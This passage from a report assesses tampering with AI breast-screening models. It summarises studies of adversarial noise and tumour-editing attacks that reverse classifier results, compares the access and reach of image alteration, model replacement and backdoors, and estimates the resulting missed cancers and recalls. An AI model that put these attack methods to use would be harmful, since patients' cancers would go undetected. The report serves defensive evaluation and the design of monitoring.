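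The simulated attacker had no access to the target model, so the researchers trained a stand-in model that used only the current mammogram, designed noise to mislead it, and gave the noisy images to the target. They also used the earlier mammogram to choose among altered versions of the current one. For a woman with cancer, they chose the version most similar to her earlier, healthy mammogram.

The attack lowered the target model's AUC from 0.704 to 0.205, so the model usually gave women without cancer higher scores than women with cancer. Adversarial training prevented this reversal, but the AUC still fell from 0.685 to 0.548, only slightly better than chance.

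The attack was weaker when the stand-in was a different type of network from the target. It lowered the AUC to 0.418 instead of 0.205. An attacker who knew little about a commercial product's design might therefore do less damage than the main result suggests. The attacker would also need the woman's earlier mammogram to choose the most effective altered version.

### Can software detect altered images?

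Software can detect some kinds of noise much better than people can. Joel and colleagues trained five detectors to separate noisy images from clean ones. When the noise was strong enough to cut the classifier's accuracy to 23.9%, the best detector sorted every mammogram correctly and the worst sorted 67.1% correctly. Weaker noise was harder to detect, but it changed fewer of the classifier's answers.

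The team then tested the classifier on a set in which half the images were noisy. Removing the images that the best detector flagged raised accuracy from 50.2% to 76.4%, about the normal level. A screening programme could not leave those women out, so it would have to recover the original images or have radiologists read the examinations without AI. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* reports detection of up to 100% on chest X-rays, but only with a threshold chosen by hand for each model and after discarding images with low confidence.

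A detector for noise may not recognise an edited tumour. *Machine Learning based Medical Image Deepfake Detection* (Solaiyappan and Wen, 2021) compared eight methods for finding inserted and removed tumours on CT scans and reported near-perfect accuracy. *MedForge* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) introduced a much larger test with 30,000 real images, 30,000 with lesions inserted and 30,000 with lesions removed. Its detector marks the suspicious area and then gives an explanation for its result, so that a doctor can check it. The images are chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and photographs of the retina, so the detector's accuracy on mammograms is unknown.

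### Newer tools and commercial products

Editing tools have improved since the 2021 study. The Pittsburgh team had to train its own generators, whereas Chen and colleagues altered scans with ten existing image editors that follow written instructions. This suggests that an attacker now needs less skill, at least for the types of scan Chen's team used.

The closest recent work on mammograms has a legitimate purpose. In *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification*, Garcia, Mourão and colleagues (2026) replaced marked lesions with artificial healthy tissue to create extra training images. Adding these images to the training data made all four of their classifiers somewhat better at finding cancer. A radiologist with more than 35 years' experience rated 70 altered and 30 real mammograms without knowing which were altered. The altered ones scored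 slightly lower, but the ratings largely overlapped. Small lesions were easier to replace convincingly than large ones. The researchers did not test whether the edits would reverse a classifier's answer, so the results are evidence of realistic editing, not of a successful attack.

*MAM-E*, a 2024 study, generated whole artificial mammograms. A radiologist with 30 years' experience could not tell them from real ones (AUC 0.49). The software could also insert lesions into real mammograms, but no radiologist assessed those.

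The search found no published test of altered mammograms on a commercial screening product. It also found little independent replication of the Pittsburgh work, because the 2021 study, the adversarial training study and the attack on models that use earlier mammograms share several researchers. Commercial products may be harder to fool, since they are more accurate and usually combine several views, but measuring how much harder would require testing them.

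### Altered images compared with a tampered model

The number of cancers a tampered model would miss would depend on what the attacker had trained it to do, which could be to miss nearly every cancer or only those in a small group of women. The success rates in these experiments cannot be used to predict that number. The Pittsburgh figure of 42 out of 44, for example, depends on how well a generator erased tumours.

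The radiologists' results do not apply to tampered models either. They show how often specialists notice a fake image, but a tampered model would give a wrong score to a genuine one. The tumour would still be visible in the image, and a radiologist could find it if they looked and did not trust the score too much.

The classifiers in these experiments performed normally on clean images and failed on altered ones, so an ordinary accuracy test did not reveal how they would behave under attack. This finding also applies to a model with a backdoor, although the cause is different.

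The table compares the access each hypothetical attack would need and how far it could reach. Its yearly totals use the figures Lunit claims for its sites in the Americas.

| Attack | Access needed | Women affected | What the radiologist sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a tumour in or out | Permission to change images before the reading, and a suitable editing tool | One for each altered examination | The false image |
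| Adding faint noise | The same permission, and either the model's weights or a similar stand-in | One for each altered examination | The real tumour |
| Installing a program that alters images automatically | Control of a hospital system that the images pass through | Potentially everyone screened there while it runs | A false image or a real tumour, depending on the method |
| Replacing the model at one site | Permission to change the installed software | About 3,000 examinations a year at an average site | The real tumour |
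| Changing the model before release | Access to the vendor's training data, training computers or release system | Up to about a million examinations a year, if all sites use that version | The real tumour |

An attacker who wants to harm one particular woman may find it easier to alter her images than to corrupt a model. To affect many women by altering images, the attacker would have to keep altering new ones or install a program to do it. A single change to a model is enough to affect many women, although a backdoor affects only examinations that contain its trigger.

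Becker and colleagues drew a similar distinction in 2018 between two hypothetical attacks. A focused attack would misdiagnose a chosen person, such as a politician. In a generalised attack, altered software on many machines would stay inactive most of the time but occasionally cause a wrong diagnosis. They tested neither attack in their experiment, and they did not consider the technology advanced enough at the time to make such an attack imminent.

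The defences also differ. Adversarial training can make a model more resistant to noisy images, but it does not stop someone from changing the weights afterwards. A detector that checks mammograms would find nothing wrong if the images were genuine and only the model had changed. It might pick up a backdoor trigger that someone had added to an image, but not a trigger that occurs naturally in mammograms.

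## What would wrong results do to the women screened?

A tampered model could harm a woman by giving her cancer a falsely low score or a healthy breast a falsely high one. Evidence on the consequences comes from ordinary screening, where readers miss some cancers and recall many healthy women. None of the patient studies in this section involved tampering, and the worked examples are hypothetical.

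### From a low score to a later diagnosis

A falsely low score delays a diagnosis only if the radiologists also miss the tumour or never see the image. The tumour may then keep growing until it causes symptoms between screenings (an interval cancer) or shows up on the next screening mammogram, about three years later in the UK.

*Radiological features of screening-detected and interval breast cancers and subsequent survival* (Nykänen, Sudah and colleagues, 2024) gives an idea of how often each happens. It covers patients at a hospital in eastern Finland, where women are invited for screening every two years. Specialists reviewed earlier screening mammograms and found 127 women with a visible tumour that the original readers had missed.

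| | Cancer found at a later screen | Interval cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 99 | 28 |
| Average time since the earlier mammogram | 755 days | 521 days |
| Average tumour size | 15 mm | 23 mm |
| Cancer in the lymph nodes | 21% | 54% |
| Spread to distant organs | 1 woman | 4 women |

Nearly four in five of these cancers were found at a later screen, and most of those were still small. The other 28 women had more advanced disease, even though doctors diagnosed it almost eight months sooner on average. Their tumours also grew faster on average, so the table does not measure the harm from delay alone. With three years between screens, symptoms would have more time to develop, and the share of interval cancers would presumably be higher.

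### How interval cancers differ from screen-detected ones

*A comparison of tumour characteristics of screen-detected and interval cancers* (Kilburn-Toppin, Rothwell and colleagues, 2026) examined 463 screen-detected and 260 interval cancers among 55,010 women at one English site. *Risk factors for interval breast cancer* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) examined 883 screen-detected and 251 interval cancers in two Swiss cantons. In the table, grade 3 means the cells look very abnormal, which usually goes with fast growth. Triple-negative tumours lack the three receptors that several important breast cancer drugs act on.

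| Feature | Source | Screen-detected | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median size | Kilburn-Toppin and colleagues | 14 mm | 21.5 mm |
| Grade 3 | Kilburn-Toppin and colleagues | 15.3% | 31.2% |
| In the lymph nodes (invasive cancers) | Kilburn-Toppin and colleagues | 16.3% | 36.4% |
| Triple-negative (invasive cancers) | Kilburn-Toppin and colleagues | 5.6% | 11.4% |
| Stage III or IV, the most advanced | Subelack and colleagues | 4.6% | 22.3% |
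| Alive seven years after diagnosis | Subelack and colleagues | 96.4% | 92.9% |

Larger studies have found similar differences in the tumours. *A comparative analysis of risk factor associations* followed 517,555 women in England and found that the odds of the cancer having reached the lymph nodes were 2.3 times as high for interval cancers as for cancers found at screening.

The evidence on survival is less consistent. In *The association between intrinsic breast cancer subtypes, mammography screening and prognosis*, Palmi, Murtola and colleagues (2025) found that Finnish women with interval cancers had 1.40 times the risk of death of women with screen-detected cancers (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.68). The difference was clear for the two most common tumour types but not statistically significant for triple-negative tumours or for HER2-positive ones, which have too much of a growth-promoting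 protein. The team excluded cancers that had already spread to distant organs, so the comparison omits some of the worst outcomes.

In Korea, by contrast, *Risk Factors and Mortality Among Women With Interval Breast Cancer* (Song, Tran and colleagues, 2024) found no clear difference in deaths from all causes between 8,702 women with interval cancers and 9,492 with screen-detected ones. The risk of death was 1.18 times as high for cancers diagnosed 6 to 12 months after the screen. But the study excluded cancers diagnosed in the first six months after a negative screen because the researchers regarded them as false negatives. Those cancers most resemble the ones a tampered model would miss, so the Korean result is only weak reassurance.

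Later stage at diagnosis may explain much of the difference in survival. When Subelack and colleagues compared women at the same stage, they found no significant difference for stages I to IV, but they had only 67 women at stage III. *Improved stage-specific survival in screen-detected breast cancer in Denmark* does report a gap within stages. At stage III, five-year survival, excluding deaths from other causes, was 90.5% for women whose cancer was found by screening and 80.7% for women who had been screened at some point but whose cancer was found through symptoms.

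None of these comparisons measures the harm from missing a particular cancer. Researchers count survival from diagnosis, so an earlier diagnosis lengthens it even if the woman lives no longer. A woman who dies of a tumour in 2035 has survived nine years if screening found it in 2026, but only seven if symptoms revealed it in 2028. Fast-growing tumours are also more likely to appear between screens, and they tend to be more dangerous no matter when doctors find them.

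### Was the cancer visible on the earlier mammogram?

Many interval cancers could not have been found at screening. To estimate how many, radiologists re-examine the earlier mammogram once they know where the cancer was. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, Norwegian reviewers sorted the cancers into four categories: those with no finding that justified a recall, two intermediate categories for faint or unspecific signs, and those with obvious findings that suggested a possible reader error.

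In the English cohort, about 13% of the invasive interval cancers that reviewers could classify were visible in hindsight. An older review, *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* (Houssami and Hunter, 2017), reports that 20% to 25% were missed cancers. Reviewers find signs of cancer more often when they know they are looking at an interval cancer, so the result depends on the review method.

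The visible cancers may be more dangerous. Kilburn-Toppin and colleagues found that 52% of them were grade 3, compared with 33% of those that had not been visible, but there were only 29 visible cancers and the difference was not statistically significant. In Welsh data from 1998 to 2001, which Houssami and Hunter cite, 55% of women with missed cancers were alive ten years after diagnosis, compared with 77.5% of those whose cancers had not been visible. Treatment has changed since then, and the more recent Finnish study found no significant difference in survival, although with 28 missed interval cancers it could have been too small to detect one.

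A tampered model could deprive women of the benefit of software that detects signs radiologists overlook. It would not change the outcome for a cancer that neither radiologists nor working software could have found. Green Prophet, a news site, reports that in the studies covered by a US review, AI picked up between 5% and 78% of the interval cancers that were visible in hindsight. That range is too wide to say how many women would lose that benefit.

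The cancers missed through tampering could also be easier to see than those missed today. In the English cohort, two people read every examination, and reviewers later judged only one interval cancer to have been clearly malignant on the earlier mammogram. If tampered software read alone, it could miss large, obvious tumours. Studies of ordinary interval cancers include almost no such cases, so they are a poor guide to how those women would fare.

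### Sixty cancers with falsely low scores

Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women, 600 of whom have cancers that double reading would find, and a tampered model gives 60 of these cancers falsely low scores. The number of women diagnosed late depends on who else reads the images.

| Who reads the 60 examinations | Share of the 60 found | Cancers found | Cancers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists, whatever the score | 100% | 60 | 0 |
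| One radiologist who does not rely on the score | 86% | about 52 | about 8 |
| One radiologist who trusts the low score too much | 60% | 36 | 24 |
| AI alone | 0% | 0 | 60 |

The example rests on these assumptions:

- The 600 cancers are a round number, between the detection rates of the two groups in the MASAI trial.
- The 60 falsely low scores are invented. No experiment has measured how many cancers a tampered mammography model would affect.
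- The 86% comes from Scottish screening data and is an average for all cancers. A single reader would find fewer of the 60 if the tampering affected mainly small or faint tumours.
- The 60% is an illustration of automation bias, not a measured rate.
- Double reading finds all 60 because the example counts only cancers that it would find.

The table follows from a short formula:

missed cancers = C × t × (1 − r)

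C is the number of cancers that double reading would find, t is the share of those cancers that the model wrongly scores as low, and r is the share of these misscored cancers that the remaining human reading finds. For one unaided reader, this gives 600 × 0.10 × 0.14, or about 8.

The last two factors matter equally, so halving the share of cancers that human readers overlook protects women as much as halving the number of false scores. With one unaided reader, tampering would have to lower the scores of about 430 of the 600 cancers to cause 60 misses, compared with only 60 if the AI reads alone. A programme can therefore limit the damage through its reading rules even if it cannot tell whether its model is sound.

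Other workflows don't match any single row. In MASAI's form of triage, the one remaining radiologist sees the low score, so the result could lie between the second and third rows or outside that range. If AI replaces the second reader, the radiologist and the software disagree about the 52 cancers the radiologist finds, and those cases go to arbitration. If the arbitrators wrongly sided with the software in one case in ten, they would add about 5 missed cancers to the original 8.

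A missed cancer in this example is a delayed diagnosis, not a death. If the 24 cancers in the third row followed the Finnish pattern, a later screen would find about 19, and about 5 would appear as interval cancers. Estimating deaths would require a model of how the delay changes a woman's chance of dying from each type of tumour. A limited search found no published model that does this for cancers missed at screening.

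### From a high score to an unnecessary recall

In most workflows, human readers also have to accept a falsely high score before it leads to a recall. In triage, two radiologists read any examination with a high score, and they can dismiss the result. A model that gave too many normal examinations a high score would therefore first take up radiologists' time. It would harm the women screened if radiologists trusted the scores and recalled these women.

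About 4% of women screened in England are recalled, and around 77% of those recalled do not have cancer, according to *Healthcare professionals' experiences of caring for women with false‐positive screening test results*. That makes about 65,000 false positives a year.

Most women feel great relief when they get the all-clear, but worry about breast cancer can persist for up to three years. The Dutch paper *Predictors of re-attendance at biennial screening mammography following a false positive referral* cites evidence of anxiety and lower quality of life that often last more than a year.

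Some recalled women also have a biopsy. Needle biopsies are generally safe, though they can cause pain, bleeding or infection. Surgical biopsies carry more risk. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports infection after 4% to 6% of them and haematoma, a collection of blood under the skin, after 2% to 10%. It also cites an estimate that false-positive mammograms cost the US about $2.8 billion a year. That figure is a poor guide to Europe, because US radiologists recall 10% to 12% of women at each round, while organised European programmes generally aim for about 3% to 7%. A limited search found no current cost per recall for England.

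Some women do not return for screening after a false alarm. *False-Positive Results and Return to Screening Mammography* (Miglioretti, 2024) summarises a study of more than 3.5 million US mammograms. After a correct normal result, 77% of women returned within 30 months, compared with 67% after a false positive that led to a biopsy recommendation and 61% after one that led to a repeat mammogram in six months. After two six-month repeats in a row, 56% returned.

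The effect of a false positive on later attendance seems to vary between programmes. Wang and colleagues cite other data in which attendance fell by only about 3%. Squillace, Pizzi and colleagues found in *Subsequent attendance in a breast cancer screening program after a false-positive result* (2021) that 80.2% of 4,847 women in Bologna returned.

Skipping later screening is a particular concern for women who have had a false positive because they are more likely to develop breast cancer. The Swedish study *Breast Cancer Incidence After a False-Positive Mammography Result* found that 11.3% of them did so within 20 years, compared with 7.3% of other women. But the women with false positives in that study had something on their mammograms that worried a radiologist. If a tampered model raised scores at random, the women recalled because of it would have only an average risk, though they would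 still lose the protection of later screening if they stopped attending.

If tampering raised the recall rate from 5% to 10%, an extra 5,000 of every 100,000 women screened would be recalled. If the programme still found the same 600 cancers, the share of recalled women who have cancer would fall from 12% to 6%. Assessment clinics would also have to see twice as many women, which could delay diagnosis for the 600 who have cancer.

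The effect on later attendance is uncertain. If 77% of the extra 5,000 women would normally have returned, a 3% fall in attendance would mean about 100 fewer returning. About 500 fewer would return if every woman were affected as strongly as the US women whose doctors recommended a biopsy.

### Could the extra recalls prevent interval cancers?

More recalls sometimes find more cancers, so a rise in the recall rate is not always purely harmful. *Association between Screening Mammography Recall Rate and Interval Cancers in the UK* (Burnside, Vulkan and colleagues, 2018) analysed 5.1 million screening episodes at 84 units of the NHS programme between 2005 and 2008. The units recalled between 1.64% and 8.42% of women. Those with higher recall rates tended to have fewer interval cancers, with about one fewer for every 80 to 84 additional recalls.

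The trade-off depended on age and on whether a woman had been screened before. Ridley's *Less isn't always more with breast screening recall rate* gives the detailed figures.

| Group | Extra recalls for one fewer interval cancer |
|---|---|
| Age 50 to 54 | 89 to 96 |
| Age 55 to 59 | No significant relationship |
| Age 60 to 64 | 70 to 73 |
| Age 65 to 69 | 55 to 58 |
| First screen | 176 to 186 |
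| Later screens | 79 to 83 |

At the overall rate, 5,000 extra recalls would go with about 60 fewer interval cancers, but a tampered model should not be credited with that benefit. The study did not prove that the extra recalls prevented the cancers, because the units it compared may also have differed in their staff, equipment and patients. Radiologists in those units also recalled women because they had seen something suspicious, whereas a tampered model could cause recalls without any suspicious finding.

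If tampered scores led to recalls at random, the benefit would be much smaller. There were 3.1 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the study, so 5,000 women chosen at random would include about 16 who would later have one. Many of those tumours would be too small to find, or would not yet exist, on the day of the assessment.

Careful radiologists also find very few extra cancers once they recall more than a certain share of women. Modelling cited in *An analysis of screen-detected invasive cancers by grade* puts this threshold at about 7% for first screens and 4% for later ones in the NHS programme. Most of the extra cancers found above these rates are less aggressive forms that have not grown beyond the milk ducts.

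### Errors concentrated in one group

The same number of false scores can be a small risk for everyone or a very large one for a few women. Women with dense breasts are an obvious group to consider, because dense tissue can hide tumours from radiologists as well. In the English cohort, 69% of interval cancers were in women with dense breasts, compared with 38% of screen-detected ones. (The pattern does not appear everywhere. Song and colleagues found that, after allowing for other factors, cancers in the densest breasts were slightly less likely to be interval cancers than those in the least dense.)

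About 11% of the screen-detected cancers in the English cohort were in women with extremely dense breasts, the highest of four density categories. That would be 67 of the 600 cancers in the example. The table compares the results if the 60 false scores are spread evenly or all fall within this group. Both cases assume that one radiologist trusts the scores too much and finds 60% of the affected cancers.

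| Where the 60 low scores fall | Cancers found in the whole programme | Cancers found in women with extremely dense breasts |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly across all women | 576 of 600 (96%) | about 64 of 67 (96%) |
| Only in women with extremely dense breasts | 576 of 600 (96%) | 43 of 67 (64%) |

The programme's average is the same in both cases, but in the second, more than a third of the women in the group have their cancer missed. The real share could be higher, because a radiologist would probably find fewer than 60% of the affected tumours when dense tissue obscures them. Doctors also expect more interval cancers in dense breasts, so they could attribute a rise to the tissue.

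An error concentrated in one group of women can also cause later screens to miss the same cancer. Readers found most of the overlooked cancers in the Finnish study at a later screen. But if a model gives falsely low scores to dense breasts, a woman whose breasts are still dense at her next visit will get another low score. Where AI reads alone, her cancer could go undetected until she has symptoms.

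Similarly, if a tampered model made its errors only on images from one manufacturer's X-ray machines, the harm would fall on women in the towns whose clinics use those machines, and women who went back to the same clinic would face it again. A limited search found no figures on screening errors by manufacturer, but the mammography model that Tsue and colleagues trained remained biased toward images from one machine model even after they had corrected other problems.

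False alarms can be concentrated as well. If 10,000 of the 100,000 women are screened on the affected machines and their recall rate rises from 5% to 15%, the programme's overall rate rises only to 6%, well within the range of the 84 NHS units. The same number of false alarms would keep more women away from screening if they fell mainly on Asian and Hispanic women, who were the least likely to return after a false positive in the US study.

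## Would radiologists or screening statistics reveal the problem?

A tampered model could be discovered if a radiologist noticed that its scores did not fit the images, or if the programme's figures for recalls and cancers changed. Both are much more likely to expose a model that flags too many healthy women than one that misses a few more cancers. The evidence comes from experiments in which radiologists received wrong advice and from AI systems that failed without tampering. The calculations of how long a drop in cancer detection would stay hidden are hypothetical.

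### How often do radiologists follow wrong advice?

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on the subject. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave them reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

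| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the ratings right when the AI's advice was wrong. A correct rating meant the right BI-RADS category, so a wrong one was not necessarily a missed cancer. Sánchez warns against applying these percentages directly to practice, because the AI was simulated.

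A newer experiment found a smaller effect. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes how Filippo Pesapane's team in Milan gave six breast radiologists 200 examinations, half of them with cancer. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's recommendations up or down by one category, making them wrong but plausible. When the radiologists saw the altered advice before deciding, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36%). When they decided first and then saw the advice, they changed a correct answer to match it in 61 of 180 cases (34%).

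This experiment resembles tampering more than the other reader experiments do, because someone who altered the software between the model and the radiologist's screen could change the advice in the same way. But it had only six readers and used an error rate far above that of a working product, so it is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

Heatmaps, which colour the parts of the image that most influenced the model, roughly halved both rates, to 18% and 17%. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because the readers used the heatmaps in the last of three sessions. Heatmaps might help less against a tampered model. The Milan team changed the recommendations, but the heatmaps presumably still came from the unaltered model, so they could contradict the false advice. If someone had changed the model itself, the same corrupted weights would produce both the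 heatmap and the score.

### Wrong alarms and missing alarms

When the software raises a false alarm, the radiologist can examine the marked area and dismiss it if it is only overlapping tissue. When the software fails to flag a cancer, its output looks the same as it would for a healthy woman. More than 99% of women screened have no cancer, so accepting a result with no alarm is nearly always the right decision.

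Taib, Partridge and colleagues measured both in *Automation bias in action* (2026). Ten readers from the NHS programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later they read the same cases with marks from Lunit's software. The team had deliberately included 14 cancers that the software had missed and 14 healthy women whose mammograms it had wrongly marked.

For the cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. For the false marks, their median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so they wrongly recalled fewer healthy women with AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram with three false marks, whose highest suspicion score was 35 out of 100. Six of the ten readers picked out an area for recall without AI, but only two did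 with it. The low scores may have reassured some readers.

Both changes meant fewer recalls, and the session with AI always came second. Some of the drop in sensitivity may therefore reflect a general reluctance to recall in that session rather than trust in the software. The missed cancers were also ones that a working product had failed to find, so they were probably harder to see than average. A tampered model could miss obvious tumours, which more readers would presumably notice, but the experiment cannot show how many more.

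Eye-tracking suggests how a missing AI mark affects radiologists' reading. When the AI left a cancer unmarked, Taib's readers fixed their gaze slightly less often than they had without AI (0.44 times a second instead of 0.47). In an earlier Dutch experiment with 12 radiologists and 150 cases, readers with AI spent more time on the areas it flagged and less on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. Their accuracy improved, because focusing on flagged areas helps when the software is right.

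Advice to rely on low scores has the same weakness. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes a team at the University of California, Los Angeles, as saying that "radiologists can likely trust low-risk AI results" in a programme with yearly screening. The team based this on its AI having missed few cancers, which were commonly small. The advice may be sound for a model working as intended, but radiologists who followed it would not question a tampered model's falsely low scores.

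In real screening, radiologists often reject an alarm. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports on the consensus conferences in ScreenTrustCAD, a study of 54,991 women. Radiologists at these conferences recalled 14.2% of the women flagged by one radiologist alone, but only 4.6% of those flagged by the AI alone. Yet 22% of the women recalled on the AI's flag alone had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those recalled on a single radiologist's flag. The radiologists may have distrusted the software, or it may have picked up signs that people find hard to see.

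*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* supports the same conclusion. When the first reading was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the correct final decision if that reading came from AI rather than from a person. They also dismissed a few correct AI alarms.

Not all radiologists are this sceptical. The inexperienced ones in the Dratsch experiment were especially prone to follow suggestions that were too high. But a programme with experienced readers and a consensus conference has a reasonable defence against false alarms. It has no equivalent defence when the AI fails to flag a cancer, because the conference reviews only cases that someone has flagged.

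### Could one radiologist notice a pattern?

Even a radiologist who catches every cancer might not notice that the model had changed. If she reads 5,000 examinations a year and screening finds 6 cancers per 1,000 women, she sees about 30 cancers. Going by the older model version described earlier, about 4 of these would not get the top score even without tampering. If tampering lowered the scores of a tenth of all cancers, that number would rise to about 7, spread over the year.

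A radiologist might not remember her disagreements with the model unless she wrote them down. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, advises radiologists to write a line each time they overrule the model or let it overrule them. After a year, the notes would show where the software fails in that department. He also recommends forming an opinion before opening the AI's result. His own experiment gives this only weak support, because radiologists who decided first were misled almost as often as those who saw the advice first. Recording the first opinion is still useful because it shows afterwards whether the radiologist or the model made the mistake.

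Another approach is for the software to flag its unreliable scores. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram* (Hall, 2026) reports a conference presentation on a system that sorts its results into reliable positives, reliable negatives and uncertain cases. Sensitivity was 95% with these labels, 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without AI. The researchers want larger reader studies before drawing firm conclusions. The labels would protect against tampering only if they came from something the attacker had not changed, because a corrupted model could give a cancer a low score and label that score reliable.

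Long experience with a product may even make a change harder to notice. Paola Clauser, a radiologist who wrote an editorial on the Taib experiment, warns that readers used to good performance might overlook a change after an update to the AI or the mammography machine (quoted in Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). Scottish researchers had already found a failure that followed an update to the machine.

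### The software upgrade in Scotland

The study covered 55,916 routine screening examinations of women aged about 50 to 70 in the Grampian region between April 2016 and March 2019. All the images came from five Hologic Selenia Dimensions X-ray machines. Kheiron Medical Technologies ran its commercial AI product, Mia 2.0.1, on the stored images without access to the women's diagnoses. Mia gives each examination a score between 0 and 1. Academic researchers calculated the results. Nobody had tampered with the model, and its output did not affect any woman's care.

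The first problem was that the threshold the vendor had set in advance, 0.1117, was too low for the scores the AI generally gave on these machines. At that threshold, the AI would have recalled 47.7% of the women, while the screening service had actually recalled 5.0%. The AI still ranked examinations well, with an AUC of 0.95, but the vendor had not previously evaluated it on this model of machine.

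The researchers therefore gave the vendor 16,204 examinations to set a local threshold, which came out at 0.2938. This led to the second discovery, that the AI's monthly recall rate had jumped on four of the five machines, at different times.

The explanation was in the image headers, the technical information that a mammography machine stores with each picture. They showed that the jumps coincided with a software upgrade on the machines from version 1.7 to 1.8. The fifth machine, a mobile unit, did not get the upgrade during the study. The AI model stayed the same throughout.

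| | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| AI's monthly recall rate | 8.3% to 13.2% | 23.8% to 38.6% |
| First reader's monthly recall rate | 3.8% to 6.9% | 2.5% to 7.9% |
| First reader's sensitivity | 85.4% | 87.9% |
| First reader's specificity | 95.1% | 95.6% |
| New AI threshold | 0.2712 | 0.4319 |

Several enhancements in the upgrade may have changed how the images looked. Human readers coped with the new images, but the AI's recall rate roughly tripled. The vendor then set a separate threshold for each software version. Because few women with cancer had been screened after the upgrade, the researchers supplied 35 more cancer cases from one of the upgraded machines to make the new version's threshold more reliable.

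The researchers tested the two thresholds on the 45,444 examinations that the vendor had not used to set them. The AI's recall rate fell from 48.3% to 13.0%, still more than twice the first human reader's 5.4%. The AI would have caught 277 of the 303 screen-detected cancers (91.4%), compared with 261 for the first reader (86.1%). *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, uses the case to warn buyers that they get a specific version calibrated for specific hardware, and that both will change during a screening contract.

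The cause appeared to be the X-ray machines rather than the model, because the AI's version had not changed, human readers recalled about as many women as before, and the jumps happened on different dates. A tampered release would normally affect every machine from the day it was installed. A hospital can make this comparison only if it keeps the image headers and knows which AI version produced each score.

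The failure was also easy to see because it pushed the scores of thousands of healthy women above the threshold, which raised the recall rate sharply. If the upgrade had instead lowered the scores of a few cancers, no change would have been visible on the same graph.

### AI recall in recent UK trials

Google's AI system had similar trouble with its threshold at two London screening services in late 2023 and early 2024. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues ran it in the background on 9,266 current examinations at 12 sites, without influencing the readers (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, 2026). The women's outcomes were not yet known, so the team used recall as a stand-in for accuracy. They wanted the AI's recall rate to be no more than two percentage points above the first reader's.

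| Service and period | AI recall | First reader's recall | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1, first threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% | 7.5 |
| Service 1, adjusted threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% | 2.0 |
| Service 2, first threshold | 12.3% | 5.3% | 7.0 |
| Service 2, adjusted threshold | 10% | 4.7% | 5.3 |

After about two weeks, the team saw that both services were far above the target and chose a stricter threshold. That brought the first service to the limit, but the second stayed well above it.

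The team had chosen the original threshold using mainly images from 2016. Since then the services had introduced newer machines, and the human readers had become more cautious about recalling women. In the team's study of 115,973 past examinations, the AI recalled 10.9% of women screened on the Selenia Dimensions, the machine used in Scotland, compared with 6.3% on an older Hologic model. The system still ranked examinations well in London, with an AUC of 0.98 for individual breasts in both studies.

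Kelly and colleagues spotted the excess recalls quickly, but they could not have detected missed cancers as quickly. The London study lasted about eight weeks at each service and included 73 screen-detected cancers, and the results varied a lot from week to week. The team says even two months of data from two services was not enough to judge whether the AI treated different groups of women fairly.

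In a companion study of 50,000 women, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 22 readers arbitrated 8,732 cases. They dismissed many of the AI's false alarms but also overruled it on some women who were later diagnosed with an interval cancer.

GEMINI, a trial of a later version of Mia in Grampian, simulated 17 ways of adding AI to the reading of 10,889 women's mammograms. *AI mammography tool boosts detection, cuts workload* (O'Shea, 2026) reports that the best results came from using AI as the second reader or as an extra one, which found more cancers without recalling more women. If arbitrators were correcting for a large change in the AI's scores, a programme that counted only its final recalls could therefore miss the change, and the first noticeable sign would be the arbitrators' extra workload.

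### Scores that were too low on one machine

Mammography machines can also shift an AI's scores in the more dangerous direction. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran iCAD's commercial product ProFound AI 3.1 on 22,673 past mammograms from six sites in a Swiss screening programme. The sites used machines from three manufacturers. The software scores each mammogram from 0 to 100, and the researchers chose 23 as the best single threshold for all the machines.

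| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score, all women | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Median score, screen-detected cancers | 75 | 74 | 28 |
| Share of women flagged | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Screen-detected cancers not flagged | 2 of 62 | 2 of 20 | 12 of 33 |

Twelve of the 16 screen-detected cancers that the AI failed to flag were on Philips images, which made up only a quarter of all images. An iCAD executive told the researchers that the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, which may explain the difference. Lowering the threshold for Philips images to 16 reduced the unflagged cancers on them from 12 to 8. The researchers also consider withdrawing the AI from some machines. Two radiologists had read every mammogram without AI, so the low scores harmed nobody.

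A programme that used this product could have found the problem without waiting for any diagnoses, because the product flagged a much smaller share of women on one type of machine. A unit that screened 1,000 women on each type would expect about 235 flags from Siemens and 50 from Philips, a gap far too large to be chance. Comparing average scores by machine each week would also reveal a tampered model that lowered the scores of everyone screened on a particular machine.

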